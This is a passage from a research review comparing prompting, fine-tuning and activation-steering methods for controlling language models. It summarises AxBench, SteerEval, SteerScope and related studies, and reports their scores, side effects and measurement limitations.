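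Basu and colleagues blame the design, because 99.92% of concept levels were below 0.01. But that leaves 27 of the 33,732 concepts, a reasonable number of subjects for a short text. They also describe the whole library as medical, although only about 8% of it is. The larger problem is that the unsteered model barely distinguished hazards from harmless messages. It flagged 35% of the former and 30% of the latter, so almost any disturbance might have changed its answers. The researchers also replaced levels at the bottleneck, whereas Guide Labs amplifies concepts in earlier layers.

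The same study steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by adding a vector: the difference between its mean activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, Qwen caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught. The vector apparently came from the same cases used in the test, which favours it, and Qwen was better at the task to begin with. Even so, the steered Qwen did better here than the model designed for control.

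## What direct comparisons of the methods show

Basu and colleagues steered Qwen and Steerling-8B in different ways, so differences in their results could come from either the control method or the model. A direct comparison applies several methods to the same model, with the same requests and the same scorer. Researchers have published three large benchmarks of this kind since January 2025. Prompting does well in all three, but each uses a different definition of success.

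### AxBench

Wu and colleagues published the first of these comparisons, AxBench, in January 2025. The task is to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. AxBench has four sets of 500 concepts, two for Gemma-2-2B and two for Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are labels of sparse autoencoder features, taken from a different layer for each set. Methods that need training get 144 examples per concept. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction for each concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request.

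A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores nothing. These are the averages for the layer-20 concepts and for all the sets on which the researchers tested each method:

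| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | All sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, with sparse autoencoders far behind. The boundary between fine-tuning and steering is less clear than this ranking suggests. LoReFT, the best of the methods that Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning, trains small edits to the activations at several layers and leaves the weights unchanged. LoRA, which does train weights, scored slightly higher than the steering method ReFT-r1 on average but lower at layer 20 of the larger model. Full fine-tuning required so many resources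 that the researchers tried it on only 20 concepts per set.

Even prompting, the best method, often failed. An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so an average of 0.731 means that at least 27% of the prompted answers from Gemma-2-2B scored 0 because they lacked the concept, ignored the request or made no sense. For difference-of-means steering on the same concepts, at least 82% of answers scored 0.

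### Later methods that beat prompting on this score

In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* retested many of these methods, along with newer ones, in a suite called SteerScope. One test, with 50 concepts and English instructions, measured how much each method raised the AxBench score over the unsteered model's. The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's learned edit (A-PSR) gained 0.95 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.18 on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting gained 0.84 and 1.03. LoReFT also beat prompting on the smaller model, with a gain of 0.88, but did not beat it on the larger one.

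A-PSR learns to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations, yet it beats the prompt, probably partly because of its strength setting. The researchers chose the strengths with the best overall scores, 2 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, so the edit exaggerated the prompt's effect. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates a condition in much the same way.

Sparse autoencoders have improved too, but not enough to catch up with prompting. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the features that Arad and colleagues selected by their effect on the output scored higher than every other steering method in the comparison. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic feature labels with tags that users of the question site Stack Exchange had given their own posts, such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a separate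 strength for each. Their score was close to LoRA's AxBench score but below prompting's. This shows how well a well-labelled feature can work, but because they began with features that matched some tag, it does not show how often users will find such a feature for the concept they want.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This concern matters more for judging how well researchers understand a model's activations than for choosing a control method, since people choosing a method can use that training without doing it themselves.

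### From a broad aim to an exact word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that, unlike AxBench, distinguishes broad concepts from narrow ones. It covers three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language), with three levels of detail in each. For example, a model might have to make a text more redundant at the first level, do so by rephrasing each statement immediately at the second, and use the characters "(i.e.," at the third. Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training and 30 test questions per concept.

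A judge rated the concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean. Averaging the published scores over the three domains gives these results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
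| RePS (vector trained on preferences) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Xu and colleagues give slightly different averages for difference-of-means steering in their text, 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific. By either calculation, the method's score falls close to zero when the target is an exact wording, while prompting stays near 3 at every level.

This is partly because a prompt can contain the word "hooray" for the model to copy, while a steering vector has to raise the probability of that word above thousands of others at a suitable point in the text. The two answers in each training pair were also meant to differ as little as possible, so at this level their average activations may differ very little. A decoder that enforces keywords would include "hooray" every time, but SteerEval didn't test one.

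At the broadest level, steering was competitive with prompting. Of the nine cases (three domains in each of three models), the best steering method beat both kinds of prompt in two, language features in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tied with the better prompt in a third, personality in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with examples won in all three domains. Each score is based on only eight concepts, so the small leads could easily be noise.

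Where steering did well, it usually expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but lost some of that advantage in relevance or fluency. For language features in Gemma, difference-of-means steering had a concept score of 3.12, compared with 2.53 for the plain prompt, but their harmonic means were closer, at 2.98 and 2.72. Xu and colleagues think the level of detail helps explain the AxBench ranking, since many autoencoder feature labels are narrow. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by sorting the AxBench concepts by level of detail.

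### Effect against side effects

The harmonic mean includes two possible side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope measures both and nine others, by testing general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreak prompts, and refusal of harmless requests. It also measures the strength of the intended effect and has three metrics for how well a method generalises and how much it depends on its training data, for a total of 15 metrics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* applies them to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

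To combine the side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the eleven results. A drop of 0.2 in fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.1. A combined value of 0.12 therefore means an average loss of 12% of the range, which could come from moderate losses on all eleven scales or severe losses on one or two.

On both models, every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. For example, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, more than prompting did, but its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with an adjustable strength, stronger effects generally came with more damage. Methods trained to produce the intended effect had a better balance between effect and side effects than methods that only compute a direction from activations,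 such as difference of means.

A-PSR has a stronger effect than prompting, but prompting has fewer side effects, so the choice between them depends on what the user values. A user who needs a concept to be unmistakable may accept some side effects and raise A-PSR's strength, an adjustment that an ordinary prompt doesn't allow.

The finding also depends on how one weighs the side effects. The researchers recalculated the combined value with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of cases no setting of any other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the weights favoured only a few of the eleven measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about one particular side effect might therefore find another method better than prompting.

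At low strength, some steering vectors slightly raised the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which they were not meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from the vector's direction and not just from slightly disturbing the model.

SteerScope applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B. This choice favours A-PSR and LoReFT, which act at several layers and so weren't restricted to layer 20. In AxBench, difference-of-means steering of the same model scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, although the concepts also differed.

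### Fine-tuning, other languages and small training sets

SteerScope's test of other languages gives the clearest figures for fine-tuning. The researchers used the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and measured changes from the unsteered model in the same language. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the first four columns for English and the last for the average of the other languages:

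| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score | Overall gain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
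| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Full fine-tuning, tested here on only 15 concepts, made answers much less relevant to the question. Its training data contained only answers with the concept, many of them to instructions where the concept didn't belong, so the model may have learned to put the concept ahead of answering the question. LoRA used the same kind of data and reduced relevance less, but on this model it expressed the concept less strongly than prompting. On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA expressed the concept more strongly than prompting (a gain of 1.08 compared with 0.96) but lost nearly three times as much relevance.

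The two types of prompt differ from each other as much as they differ from some of the other methods. The fixed instruction, which tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, produced the largest gain in concept of any method in this test but greatly reduced relevance. The prompts that a language model wrote for each concept kept nearly all the relevance. The result of a comparison with "prompting" therefore depends on the prompt used. A-PSR would have looked much better against the fixed instruction, with almost the same gain in concept and less than half the loss of relevance.

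Prompting, A-PSR and LoRA kept 94% to 96% of their overall gain in the other languages, while full fine-tuning kept 83% and LoReFT 80%. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its gain, full fine-tuning kept 68% and difference-of-means steering kept only 46%. A method can keep most of its overall gain even when the quality of its answers changes. When Gemma-2-9B with LoRA answered in the other languages, the gain in concept rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but the loss of relevance also rose, from 0.19 to 0.51. The concept was usually still present in the other languages, and most of the loss was in relevance and fluency.

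Prompting needs no training examples, so its advantage grew when examples were scarce. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, prompting had the largest overall gain on Gemma-2-9B (1.06), followed by A-PSR (0.91), LoReFT (0.59), full fine-tuning (0.32), difference-of-means steering (0.21) and LoRA (0.09). LoRA gained 0.39 on Gemma-2-2B, so its low figure on the larger model may reflect the training settings used there more than the method itself. If the number of passes over the data stayed the same, the smaller set also meant fewer weight updates.

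HyperSteer, which generates a vector from a description, gained 0.71 on the larger model with 24 examples. It depends less on examples of any one concept because it trains a single network on all the concepts together. The other trained methods' results also depended on which 24 examples the researchers drew. On the smaller model, the standard deviation of the gain for a given concept across draws was about 0.12 for A-PSR and 0.16 for full fine-tuning.

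### Several properties at once

All three benchmarks test control of one concept at a time, whereas the request for harder but no more formal prose involves two properties. *Beyond Steering*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, found that prompting shows promise for setting the degree of one concept but does much worse with two. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* appears to be a fuller account of the same work. It tested three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters by prompting them for five levels of a property, either alone or with a level of a second property. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers in pairs, and the study calculated the rank correlation between the requested and judged orders.

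One study used pairs of properties that ought to be independent, such as humour and persuasiveness. When Llama 3.2 turned structured data into text, the correlation for humour was 0.73 when the prompt set only humour, 0.31 when it also set a fixed level of persuasiveness, and 0.17 when that level varied at random. Qwen3-14B was much more stable, with correlations of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.81. In stories by Gemma 3, the correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set a fixed level of politeness.

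Formality held up better. In arguments written by Gemma 3 and Qwen3-14B, its rank correlation stayed above 0.9 when the prompt also set assertiveness. The researchers avoided pairing formality with reading difficulty because difficult prose tends to be formal, so it is uncertain whether the correlation would stay as high for that pair. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the levels, so a high value doesn't establish that each level is the right amount.

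*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with adding several steering vectors. A longer vector dominates the sum, and vectors that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46. If all four vectors have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each vector, and adding the second pair moves it 1.46 along each. The same strength setting therefore moves the activation more than twice as far along each vector for the second pair as for the first.

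ORBIT replaces the sum of steering vectors with a single rotation. It finds the small subspace that contains all the relevant directions, identifies which properties the current token's activation points away from, and turns the activation towards those. The part of the activation outside the subspace stays unchanged. For three character traits at once in Llama-3.2-3B, a judge's average rating from 0 to 10 was 1.92 without steering, 2.33 with summed vectors and 3.75 with ORBIT. For three tones in Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding ratings were 5.21, 5.62 and 5.59, so neither method raised the rating much. Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with other steering methods but not with a prompt that requested all three properties.

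### Unintended changes in safety behaviour

Steering a model towards one safety goal may affect others without the user noticing. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models on refusal, invented facts or social bias, and measured the effects on a wide range of other behaviour, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

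All five methods caused unintended changes. Social behaviour such as flattery changed most, while reasoning hardly changed. The direction of a change was hard to predict. For example, steering models away from inventing facts shifted one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Two methods aimed at the same behaviour could have different side effects in the same model.

Applying the steering only to prompts that seemed to need it reduced the side effects in most cases but didn't eliminate them. Siu and colleagues didn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether steering has worse side effects than either. Hunter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning can also change behaviour they aren't aimed at.

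### Small models and larger ones

The models in AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope date from 2024 and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Developers now deploy far more capable models, which follow instructions better. It is unclear whether prompting's lead grows with model size, because AxBench and SteerScope compare only two sizes from one model family. In AxBench, prompting improved from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while LoRA got slightly worse. In SteerScope, however, A-PSR improved from one model to the other by slightly more than prompting did.

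Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian's study of summaries and Sprejer and colleagues' test of Auto Steer used models with up to 70 billion parameters. In both, as in the three benchmarks, prompting did less damage than steering. Neither included the learned edits that did best in SteerScope, so these studies did not test the most competitive form of steering at that size.

### Judges, concepts and tuning

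In all three benchmarks, language models rated answers for concept, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports a check of the AxBench judge in which five people each rated 30 answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge was thus about as reliable as another person, though the people agreed only moderately. Averaging thousands of ratings largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a consistent preference, for example if the judge gave higher ratings to answers that name the concept outright.

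In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training examples and judged the answers, which could have favoured some methods. SteerScope used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the examples and prompts. Prompting still did well, so prompting's AxBench result probably doesn't depend on using the same model for both tasks.

The choice of concepts is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels of autoencoder features tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A feature with a wrong label also scores low, because it is tested on something it never represented. SteerScope draws on the same list of labels, so its agreement with AxBench is not independent evidence about other kinds of property. SteerEval is a better check because it uses its own concepts.

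All three benchmarks hardly penalize a concept for being too strong unless the answer becomes less relevant or less fluent. AxBench and SteerScope give their top rating when the text clearly incorporates the concept, so someone who wants slightly more formal prose could be worse off with a method that scores 2 than with one that scores 1. The benchmarks measure whether a method can introduce a property, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it can control how strongly the property appears.

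Steering results also depend on how researchers choose the strength. In AxBench, researchers used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then scored it on the other half. Xu and colleagues used separate validation questions. In SteerScope, researchers picked strengths on the same instructions they used for evaluation, which tends to inflate scores. The inflation is probably small, because they chose only one strength per method, based on an average over thousands of answers. AxBench avoids this bias by using separate instructions for scoring, but each choice is based on only five instructions, so researchers are more likely to pick a poor strength by chance.

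### Averages and single answers

A method's average result depends on which concepts are included. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds a minimum quality to AxBench, so a steered answer's score counts only if the answer is fluent and relevant. To compare methods fairly, the researchers kept only the concepts on which every method met the minimum. When they raised the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2, the average improvement for a simple method based on principal components rose from 96% to 119%, because the stricter rule removed concepts on which the method did badly.

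Results also vary from one request to the next, which averages don't show. In the test of two properties, Llama 3.2's correlation for humour averaged 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.48 across inputs. The model put the levels roughly in the right order for some inputs and came closer to reversing them for others. Tan and colleagues found a similar spread for steering vectors. A method with a higher average may still be the worse choice for a user who has only one paragraph to rewrite and no scorer to check the result.
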